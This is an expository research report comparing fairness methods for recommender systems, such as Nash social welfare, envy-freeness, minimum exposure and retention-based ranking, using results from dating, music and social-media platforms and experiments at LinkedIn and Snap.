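*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026), by Yoji Tomita and Tomohiko Yokoyama, tests Nash social welfare where the recommended items are people. Each person gets a list of people on the other side and can send any of them a "like". Two people match only if both send a like, so the probability of a match is the product of how much each likes the other and how much attention each pays to the other's position in the list. A person envies someone on the same side if having that person's positions in the lists would give the first person more expected matches.

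Tomita and Yokoyama first generated markets with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, and again varied how much people agree about who is attractive. The table compares NSW with a method designed only to maximize the number of matches. In an envious pair, the first person envies the second, and the counts include envious pairs on both sides.

| Weight on popularity | Matches, aiming for most matches | Matches, NSW | Envious pairs, aiming for most matches | Envious pairs, NSW |
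|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136.4 | 136.0 | 21 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 107.9 | 105.6 | 84 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 738 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 90.5 | 79.6 | 2,465 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 79.5 | 71.3 | 3,877 | 2.5 |

The pattern is the same as in Saito and Joachims's markets. NSW loses almost no matches when tastes differ, and 10% to 12% of them when people largely agree. In the last row, the method designed to maximize matches leaves each person envying everyone more popular than themselves. The exception is the least popular person on each side, who envies nobody because nobody likes them and they would gain nothing from any place.

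Tomita and Yokoyama then used records from a Japanese dating service and from a speed-dating experiment of 2002–2004. They selected 200 men and 200 women from the dating service who had interacted with each other relatively often. A model used past likes and refusals to estimate how much each person would like each of the others, and the simulation treated these estimates as true.

| Data and method | Expected matches | Envious pairs |
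|---|---|---|
| Dating service: show each person whom they like best | 60 | 4,511 |
| Dating service: aim for most matches | 111 | 765 |
| Dating service: NSW | 90 | 45 |
| Speed dating: best method for matches | 180 | 1,754 |
| Speed dating: NSW | 132 | 35 |

Removing envy loses more matches here, 19% on the dating service and 27% in the speed-dating data. Whether switching to NSW would lose matches depends on how the platform recommends people now. NSW produced 50% more matches on the dating service and 99% fewer envious pairs than showing people whoever they like best, which sends everyone to the same few popular members.

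Part of the gap in the speed-dating data may come from the fast algorithm, since the slower one couldn't handle a market of that size. Tomita and Yokoyama ran both on the dating service, where the fast version of NSW found 79 matches and left 61 envious pairs, compared with 90 matches and 45 envious pairs for the slower version. The slower version needed more than 1,000 seconds for about 50 people on each side, and the dating service has millions of members.

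A platform can also apply NSW only partially. One intermediate setting in the speed-dating data produced 149 matches and 376 envious pairs, which recovered about a third of the matches lost under full NSW and still removed most of the envy.

An allocation can be nearly envy-free and still leave matches unequal. Tomita and Yokoyama also report the Gini index of matches, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and close to 1 if one person has them all. On the dating service, NSW lowered it from 0.52 to 0.38 on one side and from 0.60 to 0.48 on the other. Matches stayed quite concentrated because some people are liked by many more members than others, so they get more matches from the same places. For a creator worried about a few stars taking most of the audience, this is a fairly modest improvement.

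Counting matches may also overstate the loss under NSW. Tomita and Yokoyama point out that a popular person can meaningfully engage with only a limited number of matches, but their model gives a thirtieth match the same value as a first. If each additional match is worth less than the one before, losing some of the most popular members' matches matters less than it would if all matches had equal value. The envy result holds either way, as long as more matches are always better.

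### Whose envy a system removes

In the tests so far, envy-freeness protects the creators being recommended, but other work applies the term to users. In *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) call a recommender envy-free if every user likes their own recommendations at least as much as they would like any other user's.

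Envy-freeness among users is much easier to achieve, because one song can go to any number of listeners. If every user gets their best possible list, nobody can prefer another list, so sorting by true relevance is envy-free for users. But the same sorting leaves Ben without an audience, so envy-freeness among users doesn't guarantee creators any exposure.

The two kinds of envy-freeness can conflict. NSW ends Ben's envy by giving him the place in Omar's recommendations. But Omar likes Ada's song better, so Omar now envies Lena. Do and colleagues prove a similar result for groups of items, showing that giving each category exposure in proportion to its relevance to the user can create envy among users. For example, a listener who loves jazz and also likes folk will hear some folk, and will envy a listener who likes only jazz and so hears only jazz.

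User envy is useful for finding a platform's mistakes. Past clicks can't show how much one user would enjoy another's recommendations, so the audit that Do and colleagues propose tries them out. At each step, the auditor picks another user and shows the audited user the recommendations that person would have received. If this would take the audited user's overall experience too far below normal, she gets her own recommendations instead. The auditor keeps a range of likely values for how good each set of recommendations is for the audited user, and rules out any set that can't be noticeably better than her own. The audit reports envy if somebody's recommendations are clearly better for her, and no envy once it has ruled out everyone else's.

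Such an audit would catch an error that a check based on predicted relevance can't. In the earlier example, the platform underrates Ben's song for Lena and so never shows it to her. If the auditor shows Lena what Omar gets, she hears the song and the auditor can detect the error. The platform would still have to change the ranking to fix it.

### A minimum for creators

FairRec, which Gourab Patro and colleagues published in 2020, guarantees users envy-freeness up to one good, meaning one item on another user's list, and sets a minimum exposure for items. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that each item's maximin share here is the average exposure per item. If 1,000 listeners each see ten songs from a catalogue of 500, the average is 20 places per song. In their comparison of fairness methods, Do and colleagues let the minimum be any chosen fraction of this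 average, such as half, or ten places in this example.

FairRec protects creators only through its minimum exposure guarantee, which is weaker than a guarantee of impact. Saito and Joachims note that FairRec counts exposure but ignores position, so a jazz song could receive its 20 guaranteed places at the bottom of metal fans' lists.

Do and colleagues' own method is based on Lorenz dominance rather than on envy or a fixed minimum. A generalized Lorenz curve orders people from worst off to best off and plots the running total of what they get. Suppose five songs share ten units of exposure. If one ranking gives them 0, 1, 1, 3 and 5, the running totals are 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. If another gives them 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, the totals are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10. The second curve is never lower, so any number of the worst-off songs together get at least as much exposure under the second ranking.

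Do and colleagues draw two curves for each ranking, one for users and one for items. They call a ranking unfair if some other ranking has curves at least as high everywhere on both sides and higher somewhere. They prove that maximizing a sum of concave functions of everyone's benefits never produces an unfair ranking, provided that both users and items have some weight.

The test rules out waste but doesn't settle the main choice. Sorting, merit-proportional exposure and NSW all pass it in the Ada and Ben example, because shifting exposure to Ben always makes the listeners worse off. The weights determine how much exposure Ben gets.

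Do and colleagues compared methods on the listening histories of 1,900 users of the music site Last.fm and the 2,500 items they played most. FairRec and their method did about equally well for the worst-off tenth and quarter of users, but theirs gave users more in total. It also gave users more than the other methods when exposure had to be fairly equal, with a Gini index of 0.5 or less. When they measured inequality by the standard deviation instead, a method that targets the standard deviation directly did better. Some merit-proportional rankings were worse than theirs along both curves, as their theory predicted.

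Helping the worst off can greatly reduce the total benefit. In a friend-recommendation test with 13,000 Twitter users, the strongest setting raised the total benefit of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280 but cut the total for everyone from about 17,000 to 6,400.

### Reading a mean max envy score

Under sorting, mean max envy for Ada and Ben was 0.35. In Saito and Joachims's version, used here, this is the average over all items of the most each could gain from a swap, with gains summed over all users.

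Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, computed mean max envy and other fairness measures for four recommenders on four datasets of music, beauty products, videos and films. They also divided mean max envy by the number of users, which would make Ben and Ada's score 0.175. Every mean max envy score was 0.004 or less, so all the recommenders looked almost perfectly fair by this measure. On the video dataset, every score rounded to 0.000.

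Other measures on the same video data gave the opposite result. Between 95% and 97% of the videos that at least one user liked had an impact at least 10% below what random order would give them. That figure overstates the harm, because each video has only a few recorded fans and counts as worse off if they happen not to see it in a single set of lists. But the envy score is even less informative, because a video can't gain more interested users than it has. The videos have about eight recorded fans each, and the test holds out about a fifth of them. Dividing that fifth by 4,656 users limits the average envy to hardly more than 0.0004, whatever the lists look like.

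Rampisela and colleagues also built an extreme case with 1,000 users and 10,000 items, each of which interests exactly one user. At the start, every user sees the same ten items. Almost every other item could reach its one interested user by taking the top item's places, yet the formula gives a score of about 0.001 because that user is one of 1,000.

The score can also stay above zero when the lists are as fair as possible. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Theresia Rampisela's thesis, which appeared online in 2026, gives an example with two users who both like the same three items. Each user sees one fixed list of all three, and the positions get attention of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. In the fairest arrangement, the second list swaps the first and third items of the first list. Those two items then get 1.33 units of exposure each, and the middle item gets 1. The score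 is 1/18, or about 0.06. If both users see the same list, it rises to 7/18, the worst value possible in this market. A reader who sees 0.06 can't tell whether it is good or bad without working out these limits. Lotteries over lists would reduce the score to zero, but most recommenders that researchers evaluate produce fixed lists.

Mean max envy is useful for comparing rules on the same market, as Saito and Joachims did, but nearly useless as an absolute score. Even these comparisons need care, because Rampisela and colleagues found that fairness measures often rank different recommenders as best. Mean max envy tended to give better scores to the less accurate ones.

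The share of items that fall 10% below random order is easier to interpret, but the threshold is arbitrary, and an item that loses 11% counts the same as one that loses everything.

### Scoring with the formula that chose the ranking

Saito and Joachims, Uehara and colleagues, Tomita and Yokoyama, and Do and colleagues all calculate benefits by adding up attention times relevance, or attention alone for items in Do and colleagues' main tests. They use the same sum to choose rankings and to score them. Where the scoring uses separate data, such as the true tags in Delicious, it tests the predicted relevance, but not the amount of attention each position gets or whether benefits are additive.

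For lists with several places, the theorems guarantee that NSW is nearly envy-free only if every item has enough close substitutes. The generated markets had 50 items and were not designed to include such substitutes, yet NSW left almost no envy in lists of up to 20 places. Cases like Shah's two videos, where one would do much better in the other's places, therefore seem to be rare in markets of this kind.

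Scores of this type assume that the benefits of exposure add up, so they can't detect cases where they don't. An even split between Ada and Ben gets a perfect envy score even if a payment minimum leaves both of them unpaid, and the formula assigns a newcomer at the top of a page as many visitors as a star would draw. Saito and Joachims tried a steeper fall in attention, and Tomita and Yokoyama compared two attention curves, but both papers still added up the benefits. The random-order baseline comes from the same formula, so the scores can't show whether creators below it would leave, as Saito and Joachims expect. To find out, a researcher would have to change the rankings and compare the predicted impact with the plays, sales or income that creators actually got.

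## Models and simulations in which creators respond

In the tests on recorded data, every item remained available in the next round however little exposure it got. Real creators can quit, or adjust their effort on the next video after seeing how the last one did. Several groups have modeled one response or the other, but none of their models lets creators respond to an NSW ranking. One group starts its simulated creators with an envy-free allocation. The rest compare minimum exposure, merit-proportional exposure or prizes for rank, which bear on NSW only indirectly.

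### Keeping a niche creator

Most models of exit use a threshold. In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (2020), each provider needs a minimum amount of user engagement to remain viable, and the platform can't recommend a provider who has fallen below it. De Pasquale and colleagues work through a small market of this kind, with three creators and 210 users who each see one creator. Its relevance scores are:

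| Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Creator 1 has broad appeal, creator 2 appeals to a niche, and creator 3 appeals to almost nobody. A creator's chance of staying rises steeply with their share of total exposure, from 5% at a 7% share to 50% at a 10% share and 95% at a 13% share.

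Sorting by relevance shows creator 1 to groups 1 and 2, and creator 2 to group 3. The users' total value is 189, the highest possible, but creator 2 gets only 4.8% of the exposure and almost certainly leaves. Group 3 is then shown creator 1 instead, and the value to each of its users falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

The obvious remedy is to guarantee every creator a minimum share of exposure. If that minimum is 13%, or about 27 users, creator 2 keeps group 3 and takes 17 users from group 2. Creator 3 also gets 27 users, drawn from the large groups because reassigning them lowers the users' total least, even though they get nothing from creator 3. The total falls to 156, and about three-quarters of the loss comes from supporting creator 3.

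De Pasquale and colleagues therefore prefer a minimum exposure that rises with a creator's total relevance. The three creators' totals are 182, 59 and 1. If the platform sets the minimum high enough to give creator 2 the same 27 users, creator 3 is guaranteed less than half a user. At its highest possible level, this minimum becomes merit-proportional exposure.

They don't try NSW on this market, but it would give each creator the group with the same number, because that maximizes the product of the impacts. The impacts would be 90, 40 and 1. No creator would envy another, and each would have more impact than under random order.

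| Rule | Exposure of creators 1, 2 and 3 | Users' total at first | Users' total after likely departures | Value to each group 3 user afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 95.2%, 4.8%, 0% | 189 | 182 | 0.2 |
| Minimum of 13% for everyone | 74%, 13%, 13% | 156 | 156 | 0.9 |
| Minimum that rises with relevance | 86.8%, 13%, 0.2% | 180 | 180 | 0.9 |
| NSW | 47.6%, 47.6%, 4.8% | 131 | 145 | 0.9 |
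| α-NSW, α = 1 | 79.7%, 20.1%, 0.2% | 172 | 173 | 0.9 |

NSW keeps creator 2, but gives them nearly five times the exposure that the 10% threshold calls for, and the excess makes users worse off. It also shows creator 3 to everyone in group 3, who rate that creator at 0.1, and shows creator 2 to people who would much rather see creator 1. Creator 3 still leaves, because the model's creators respond to exposure and creator 3 gets only 4.8% of it, even though their impact is three times what random order would give them. An allocation can therefore pass both of Saito and Joachims's tests and still lose a creator.

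Sorting gives the highest total value even after creator 2 leaves. Holding creator 2 at 13% reduces group 2's value by about 9 units and prevents a loss of only 7 units for group 3. The reason to keep creator 2 in this market is the benefit to creator 2 and to the ten users who would lose most if creator 2 left.

The example also assumes that relevance captures everything a creator contributes. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that creator 3 might be the only one presenting a particular viewpoint, or might improve with an audience. In either case, a flat minimum could be the better rule.

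A platform can meet a creator's minimum exposure over many lists rather than in each one. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple controller that compares each creator's exposure so far with the amount due by that date, and raises the scores of creators who are behind in proportion to their shortfall. If sports fans mostly visit at weekends, sports creators can then get much of their exposure when promoting them does the least harm to users' recommendations.

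### Departures on both sides

In *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures*, Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024) study a platform that users as well as creators can leave. The platform shows each user a fixed number of creators. A user leaves for good if any of those creators is too far from their taste, and a creator leaves if their audience is too small. The paper proves that showing all users their favorite creators can do arbitrarily worse over time than a policy that plans for departures.

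Suppose each listener sees two musicians, each musician needs 100 listeners to stay, and a listener leaves if shown a musician whose relevance they rate below 0.8. Sixty jazz fans rate Ada and Ben at 0.95 and Cleo and Dan at 0.4. Sixty folk fans rate Cleo and Dan at 0.95 and Ada and Ben at 0.85. Sorting by relevance gives every musician 60 listeners, so all four leave and the platform is empty after one round. Showing Ada and Ben to everybody would keep those two musicians and all 120 listeners indefinitely.

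NSW produces the same lists as sorting here. The four musicians have equal impacts and none envies another, but all of them leave. The listeners' lists have 240 places in total and the four musicians need 400 between them to stay, so any rule that treats them alike will lose all four.

If only creators can leave, choosing whom to keep resembles the knapsack problem, because each creator needs a certain audience to stay and the platform has a limited number of recommendations to give. Huttenlocher and colleagues show that a fast method gets within a constant factor of the best choice. Once users can leave as well, getting within any constant factor is NP-hard. They propose a practical alternative that goes through the creators from the smallest potential audience to the largest and gives each one as many suitable users as possible. In simulations, it tends to beat methods that ignore departures.

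A platform may not know in advance which creators are worth keeping. Ben-Porat and Torkan (2023), in *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems*, model creators who leave unless they get a minimum number of recommendations in each period, such as a month. The system learns which creators matter to users and guarantees that minimum only to them. As it learns, its average loss per round compared with the best policy shrinks toward zero. NSW instead gives exposure to every creator who is relevant to at least one user.

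### Retention as the goal

A platform that wants people to stay could optimize for retention directly. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) do this for dating platforms in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, and call fairness at best a "heuristic proxy" for retention. Two of the colleagues, Yuta Saito and Yoji Tomita, had earlier worked on Nash social welfare for rankings.

Their objection is that people need different numbers of matches. Suppose two equally popular members share ten matches. One is satisfied with two and the other with eight, and each member's chance of staying rises linearly from zero to 95% at that number. Maximizing the product of their matches gives five to each, so one stays with probability 95% and the other with 59%. Giving them two and eight would bring both to 95%.

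MRet first learns a curve for each person that predicts their chance of staying from their matches so far. When a member arrives, it ranks candidates by how much the recommendation would raise the member's chance of staying plus how much it would raise the candidate's. NSW and MRet both favor people with few matches, because NSW's logarithm and most retention curves are steepest at the start. But NSW in effect uses the same curve for everyone, and that curve never levels off.

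The synthetic test had 1,000 people on each side, lists of five and 2,000 visits. The simulation picked people at random and removed each with a probability that depended on their matches so far. Showing the likeliest matches produced the most matches and random lists the fewest, but both kept almost the same share of people. MRet kept more people than either, with about 70% as many matches as showing the likeliest ones. It also kept more than FairCo, which boosts people who have had less exposure than their merit warrants. FairCo produced about as many matches as an ideal version of MRet, but spread them without regard to how many each person needed.

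For a more realistic test, Kishimoto and colleagues took 1,000 men and 1,000 women from a large Japanese dating service. They grouped each sex into five clusters and estimated retention curves from 60,000 records, counting members as retained if they logged in during February 2025 and again in March. Matches were rare in this data. MRet retained the most members, while FairCo and random lists retained far fewer than a method that aimed only for matches.

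One would expect MRet to win this comparison, since it is the only method that uses the retention curves, and the simulation removes people according to such curves. The size of its gain on a real service is less certain. Active members probably get more matches and log in more, so giving a member extra matches may raise their chance of staying by less than the curves imply.

The comparison also leaves out NSW. Kishimoto and colleagues say Tomita and Yokoyama's method is too slow to rerun at every visit, so the only fairness rule in the main tests is merit-proportional exposure. Their objection to NSW is about using matches as the benefit. If NSW multiplied the two members' chances of staying instead, it would pick two and eight. A platform that knew the curves could do this, and the half envy-free guarantee would hold if the curves are concave and start at zero.

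*Equity vs. Equality* (2026) raises the same problem for content providers. Most fairness measures assume that every provider gains from exposure in the same way, so they can fail to reflect what providers care about. Its ranking method tailors exposure to each provider's goals.

### An equal start

Because of early luck, creators who stay can still end up with a following that doesn't match their quality. Ionescu, Pagan and Hannák found in *Individual Fairness for Social Media Influencers* (2023) that even a recommender that keeps exploring guarantees fair outcomes only for the best and worst creators. Jaoua and colleagues build on that model and count an outcome as fair to a creator if their following ranks at least as high as their quality.

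Perfect fairness is possible if equal numbers of users see the creators in every order. The second-best creator then gets half as many followers as the best, the third-best gets a third, and so on. This is envy-free because every creator gets the same places in the same contexts, but it is still very unequal, even if the creators are nearly equally good. It also needs 3.6 million users for ten creators. Jaoua and colleagues therefore use ordered pairs of creators, which take up only the first two rounds before an ordinary recommender takes over.

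The 20,000 simulations each had 100 creators and 49,500 users, five users for each ordered pair of creators. All outcomes were fair after the second round, and more than 80% still were after the fifth. Without the paired start, only about 55% were fair early on, and by round 100 the figure had reached 65% with popularity-based recommendations and 70% with random ones. Creators of middling quality gained most from the paired start, and users found good creators about as quickly as without it. Five users per pair are enough only because the simulated users never misjudge quality.

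The benefit shrinks on a platform that already has a history. Jaoua and colleagues took 100 film-noir titles from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, and started the simulation from increasingly long stretches of the real record. They counted a user as following a film if the user had rated it above that user's average rating, and they used IMDb scores as a proxy for quality.

| Share of past ratings at the start | Result of the paired start |
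|---|---|
| Under 5% | over 70% of outcomes fair, better than popularity-based or random recommendations |
| About 5% | no better than the other two |
| Higher | falls toward 40%, as random recommendations do, while popularity-based ones do better |

With about 9% of the record, the weakest films did worst, reaching fair outcomes up to 20% less often than under popularity-based recommendations. One reason is that the pairs no longer treat films equally. If the second-best film is recommended mostly to people who already follow the best one, it gains no followers from them, while the third-best may gain a group of newcomers. Some unfair states are also permanent. Once every user follows the best and third-best creators, no recommendation can gain the second-best any followers.

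Only the starting point comes from real data, because the simulated users then follow the model's rule. Even so, the result counts against a rule like NSW when a platform adopts it late, because dividing new exposure equally doesn't restore the followers creators have already missed. Jaoua and colleagues suggest balancing the groups by what users already follow, so that no creator would prefer another's groups, but they have not tested this.

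### Whether equal exposure weakens effort

So far this report has treated creators' work as fixed. If creators choose its quality, sharing exposure equally may remove their reason to improve it. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) models this as a contest. Equally able creators each choose a quality, the platform ranks them by quality and gives each rank a fixed share of the audience, and creators earn the same amount for every recommendation. If all ranks get the same share, nobody gains by improving, so everyone chooses zero quality.

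The table gives the outcomes for ten creators when the cost of quality is quality squared and a quality of 1 costs as much as the whole audience is worth. The proportional row shows the outcome with the same costs and pay under a rule that doesn't depend on rank.

| How the creators share exposure | Average quality of what they make | Average quality of what users see |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0 | 0 |
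| In proportion to quality | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Equally among the top nine, nothing for the last | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Everything to the best | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Denying exposure to only the worst creator is enough to make every creator put in effort. Golrezaei and colleagues prove that this rule gives the highest average quality of any ranking rule if each improvement in quality costs creators more than the last. If each improvement costs less than the last, giving all exposure to the best creator produces higher average quality. Giving all exposure to the best creator always gives users the best content, because a few excellent items can serve everyone even when most creators put in little effort. A platform that cares about both average quality and the quality of what users see should give the top rank a larger share, the last rank nothing, and the ranks between them equal shares.

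When users agree about quality, as they do here, NSW shares exposure equally, and α-NSW with α = 1 shares it in proportion to quality. Even when tastes differ, plain NSW gives a song no extra exposure for improving by the same factor for every user, because multiplying all of a song's scores by a constant doesn't change the allocation. The same property protects creators whose scores a model underestimates by the same factor for every user.

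The fall to zero depends on paying creators per recommendation. A creator who earns per play gains from quality even if exposure is fixed, because people who see a better song are more likely to play it. With a fixed tenth of the audience and the same costs, each creator would choose a quality of 0.05, so the incentive is weak but not zero. Earnings per play are also closer to what Saito and Joachims mean by impact.

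Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, argue for fixed shares of this kind. In their model, one creator's work also improves other people's, for instance because AI writing tools draw on it. Giving all the attention to the best creator, or sharing it in proportion to quality, can then leave no stable set of choices. The paper's rule instead assigns each creator a maximum share of attention and awards that share multiplied by the creator's own quality. A rival's success then can't reduce anyone's reward. If other people's effort never lowers the return on one's own, there is always a stable outcome that all the creators prefer to any other. The platform withholds any attention the creators don't earn, whereas NSW allocates every place. Choosing the shares that give the highest total quality is NP-hard.

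When contributors differ in ability, noise in the ranking can increase effort. *Implementing Optimal Outcomes in Social Computing* (2012) considers contributors who know they have a more able rival. If the ranking is perfect, the rival will outrank them however hard they try, so they make no extra effort. A noisy ranking gives them some chance of coming out ahead, and so a reason to try. Stochastic ranking might have a similar effect, provided that better work improves a creator's odds of ranking higher.

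Guaranteeing minimum exposure can also directly increase creators' effort. In *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (Nguyen, 2025), a new creator chooses a quality level before release, gets a guaranteed number of early impressions, and wins much more exposure if enough of those viewers respond. The guarantee makes the effort worthwhile because some viewers are certain to see the result. A given number of guaranteed impressions motivates the creator most when they come early, because the creator values later rewards less.

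The pass mark also affects creators' incentive to improve. Suppose 20 people see a creator's first video. If ten of them must respond, raising the chance of a response from 50% to 60% lifts the creator's chance of passing from 59% to 87%. If 18 must respond, the same improvement lifts it from 0.02% to 0.4%, so an ordinary creator has little reason to make it. Nguyen assumes that creators earn a share of engagement and can't fake engagement.

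Nguyen's result is compatible with that of Golrezaei and colleagues because a short guarantee followed by rewards for quality encourages effort, while a permanent equal share paid per recommendation discourages it. Nash social welfare by itself provides only the permanent share.

Unequal exposure doesn't guarantee effort either. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, 2026) prove that standard learning algorithms, which adjust recommendations based on past results, lead producers' effort toward zero in the long run under typical settings. They also design algorithms that reward effort.

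### Effort against variety

Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, derive the best allocation of attention for a platform funded by advertising. In their model, creators differ in ability and work harder when they have a larger audience. Creators with tiny audiences make content hardly worth watching, so the platform does better to give no audience to creators below an ability cutoff and a substantial one to those just above it. Chen and colleagues call this jump an attention cliff.

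The platform still subsidizes creators above the cutoff by showing their work to people who don't get enough from it to justify their time. The most able creators may also get viewers from outside their category. Niche categories can disappear, since only very able creators can make a small audience worthwhile. A planner who cared only about viewers would divide creators in a similar way. Neither the platform nor the planner counts creators' own losses as a reason to share attention, though those losses are what motivate NSW.

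If the number of creators and their subjects are fixed, a minimum preserves variety, as it does for creator 2. But creators can change their subject. Providers in the simulation of *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* (2021) can make more or less content, switch topics or leave, depending on their exposure and users' reactions. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) likewise treats creators as players who adapt their content to the algorithm to gain exposure.

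Equal exposure may then reduce variety. Suppose 70 listeners want only pop and 30 want only jazz. Ada's songs have a relevance of 0.9 to the group she writes for, and Ben's have a relevance of 0.8 to his. Under sorting, Ben gets no listeners if he and Ada both write pop, so he writes jazz and has an impact of 24. Under NSW, he can write pop, take half of the pop audience and have an impact of 28. Ada also does best with pop, so nobody writes jazz.

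| Rule | Ada writes | Ben writes | Ada's impact | Ben's impact | Listeners' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | pop | jazz | 63 | 24 | 87 |
| NSW | pop | pop | 31.5 | 28 | 59.5 |

Ben served the jazz fans because of competition from Ada, and NSW protects him from that competition. With two creators, this happens whenever the smaller group is less than a third of the audience. Reserving a minimum amount of exposure for creators who serve a neglected group would avoid the problem, but a platform would have to decide which groups count as neglected.

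## Live experiments on platforms

Simulated creators follow rules written by the researcher, so a platform has to experiment to learn how real creators behave. It usually runs an A/B test, changing the ranking for a randomly chosen group of creators and comparing them with the rest. LinkedIn, Facebook, Twitter and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have tested ways of moving attention toward particular creators. Creators respond to more attention, but usually only slightly.

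### Why an ordinary A/B test misleads

Suppose 100 equally good creators have one unit of exposure each, and the platform boosts 50 of them at random. Because total exposure is fixed, the boosted creators rise to 1.2 units and the others fall to 0.8, so the test shows a 50% advantage for the boosted group. If the platform boosts everybody, each creator returns to one unit. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, make the same point about their Twitter experiment, noting that boosting all posts equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

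This problem, called interference, is one reason platforms test mostly on viewers, whose lists don't compete with each other. *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* (2019) warns that a recommender chosen for its effect on viewers can take exposure from less popular creators, and that the loss is hard to detect with a normal test.

LinkedIn's solution was to randomize whole audiences. In *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn*, Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues (2019) pick about 200,000 members, called egos, and assign all of each ego's contacts to either the new feed or the old one with equal probability. They measure only the egos' behavior. Each ego experiences something close to a full launch of the assigned version, because nearly everyone who might see the ego's posts has that version.

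The method needs about 10 million members to produce those 200,000 data points. It also usually underestimates the effect, because egos' contacts overlap. If a fifth of an ego's contacts belong to someone else's cluster or to none, and half of those have the new feed, the experiment compares egos with 90% and 10% of their contacts on the new feed, instead of 100% and zero.

Another solution is to split the platform into isolated parts, each with its own creators and viewers. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes a video platform that did this with three equal parts. The first ran an ordinary creator test, with half its creators on the new algorithm. The second used only the new algorithm and the third only the old one, and the difference between these two served as the true effect. According to the paper, this design takes too many resources for routine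 use.

Sealing off part of a platform for a test also changes the result. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Snap in which every group had the same algorithm, so any difference had to come from the design. With the share of viewers held at 10%, cutting the share of creators they could see from 70% to 10% reduced the time they spent on exploration content, meaning new posts from creators they have no connection with, by 12.3%. In a sealed part with only 2% of the platform, that time fell by 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but exploration content is where unknown creators find an audience.

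This happens because a viewer with fewer creators to choose from gets a worse best match. Shen and colleagues prove that the loss on a very large platform depends on how common exceptional matches are. If match quality has an upper limit, the loss vanishes as the catalog grows. If it has a heavy tail, so that a few matches are far better than the rest, the loss approaches 1 − p^(1/t), where p is the share of the catalog that remains and t is smaller when the tail is heavier. With p = 0.1 and t = 10, the loss is 21% however large the platform is. Creators in the sealed part lose the same percentage of engagement on average. Both groups in a real test would have this loss, so comparing them is still fair, but an extra like might matter more to creators in the sealed part than to creators on the full platform.

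A less resource-intensive approach merges the old and new rankings into one list. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) develops a version that aims to put each item in the position it would have if the ranking assigned to it were used for all items. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021) reports using a related method, UniCoRn, on a social network that makes billions of connection suggestions a day.

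### LinkedIn's tests of 2018 and 2019

In October 2018, the LinkedIn engineers Bonnie Barrilleaux and Dylan Wang described a change to the company's feed in a post called *Spreading the Love in the LinkedIn Feed with Creator-Side Optimization*. According to a summary by the technical publisher Packt, *Creator-Side Optimization* (2018), a growing number of members were posting and getting no reaction, while the most popular posts crowded out those from close contacts. LinkedIn added a term to the ranking score for how much a creator would value a reaction from the viewer. It aimed to shift about 8% of feedback from the top 0.1% of creators to the bottom 98%.

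*Feedback Shaping* (Tu, Lo and colleagues, 2019) gives that term as the chance that the viewer will react, multiplied by e^(−a), where a is the number of reactions the creator can expect anyway.

This rule is closely related to Nash social welfare (NSW). Both rules score a creator for a place by multiplying the chance of a reaction there by a weight that falls as the creator's total rises. Under NSW, the weight is one divided by the creator's impact so far.

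| Reactions the creator expects | Weight in LinkedIn's 2018 term | Weight under NSW, counting reactions as impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unlimited |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.1 |

LinkedIn's weight corresponds to a benefit of 1 − e^(−a), which reaches 95% of its maximum at a = 3 reactions. The 2018 rule therefore mainly helped creators with almost no feedback and treated 10 reactions almost the same as 1,000. It also could not guarantee anyone an audience, because the weight never exceeds 1 and the feed adds the term to the post's value for the viewer.

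*Feedback Shaping* replaced the common curve with one for each member. Tu and colleagues sampled a month of records from about 100 million active members. They trained a model to predict whether a member would post in the next week, based on the feedback the member had received in the previous month and details such as job title, country, number of connections and past activity. They estimated the member's sensitivity to feedback by raising only the feedback figure and measuring the change in the prediction. If the model gives Ben a 10% chance of posting with no reactions and a 14% chance with one, his sensitivity to the first reaction is 0.04.

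These estimates are noisy for people who rarely post, so Tu and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each member's sensitivity at several levels of feedback. The system computes the curves daily, and the feed reads off the value for the number of reactions the creator can currently expect. The score of a post for a viewer is then

α × (value of the post to the viewer) + (1 − α) × (chance that the viewer reacts) × (the creator's sensitivity).

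Suppose a viewer's feed has room for one more post. Ada's is worth 0.50 to the viewer and Ben's is worth 0.45, and the viewer has a 10% chance of reacting to either. Ada gets plenty of reactions, so her sensitivity is 0.001, while Ben's is 0.04. If the creator's term has 20 times the weight of the viewer's, Ada's post scores 0.502 and Ben's scores 0.53, so the feed shows Ben's post.

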